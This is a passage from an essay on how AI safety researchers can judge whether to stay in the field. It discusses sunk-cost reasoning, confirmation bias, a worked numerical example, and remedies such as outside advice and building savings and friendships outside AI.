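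People also have a good reason to stick with a choice when neither option is clearly better. In a paper described by the business school IESE, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie argue that people often have incomplete preferences and can rationally stay with what they picked in order to be consistent. Someone who can't rank AI safety against pandemic preparedness could move between them every year and never become good at either. Staying with one avoids this, but consistency stops being a good reason to stay once the other is clearly better.

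### Judging a field from inside it

Ignoring sunk costs won't help someone whose estimate of the field's value is biased. A person who works in AI safety may depend on the belief that the problem is urgent for their salary, most of their friends and much of their sense of purpose. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* warns that specialists become more prone to confirmation bias (the tendency to notice evidence that supports what they already think) and that their credentials and networks make the field harder to leave.

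The same bias can make people underrate the risk. Employees who build advanced AI have an interest in believing it is safe, as Bengio's admission about his own research suggests. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, as someone who found it hard to reconsider, although he could just as well honestly disagree. An exhausted safety researcher may also want to believe the danger is small, because that would make it easier to leave.

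A modest bias can reverse a decision. With five useful years left, the specialist should leave if the field is worth less than about 63% of what they once thought it was worth. Suppose an unbiased estimate would be 55%. If past investment inflates that estimate by a fifth, as it did the students' estimates for the plane, the specialist will put it at 66% and stay. Nobody knows whether the bias is that large in AI safety, but anyone whose estimate is only slightly above their own threshold should be suspicious of that estimate.

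A common check is for people to ask whether they would enter the field today with the skills they now have. The question has to include those skills, because otherwise the specialist with two years left would imagine being a beginner and wrongly conclude that they should leave. The check helps counter the feeling that leaving would waste the years already invested. It does less to correct a biased view of the risk, since someone who overrates the urgency of AI safety will answer yes.

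Outside advice can help people give less weight to sunk costs. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline as somebody else's company, the share of students who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. That was still far above the 5% who would have started it, so sunk costs influence advisers too. The best adviser would understand AI risk without earning a living from it, but such people are hard to find. A safety researcher could instead ask one person who left the field and one who stayed, and compare their reasons.

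People can also reduce what they stand to lose by changing their minds. A researcher with six months' savings and some friends outside AI can more easily conclude that the work is no longer worth doing. Savings and friendships like these are easiest to build before any doubts appear, and little is lost if the doubts never come.
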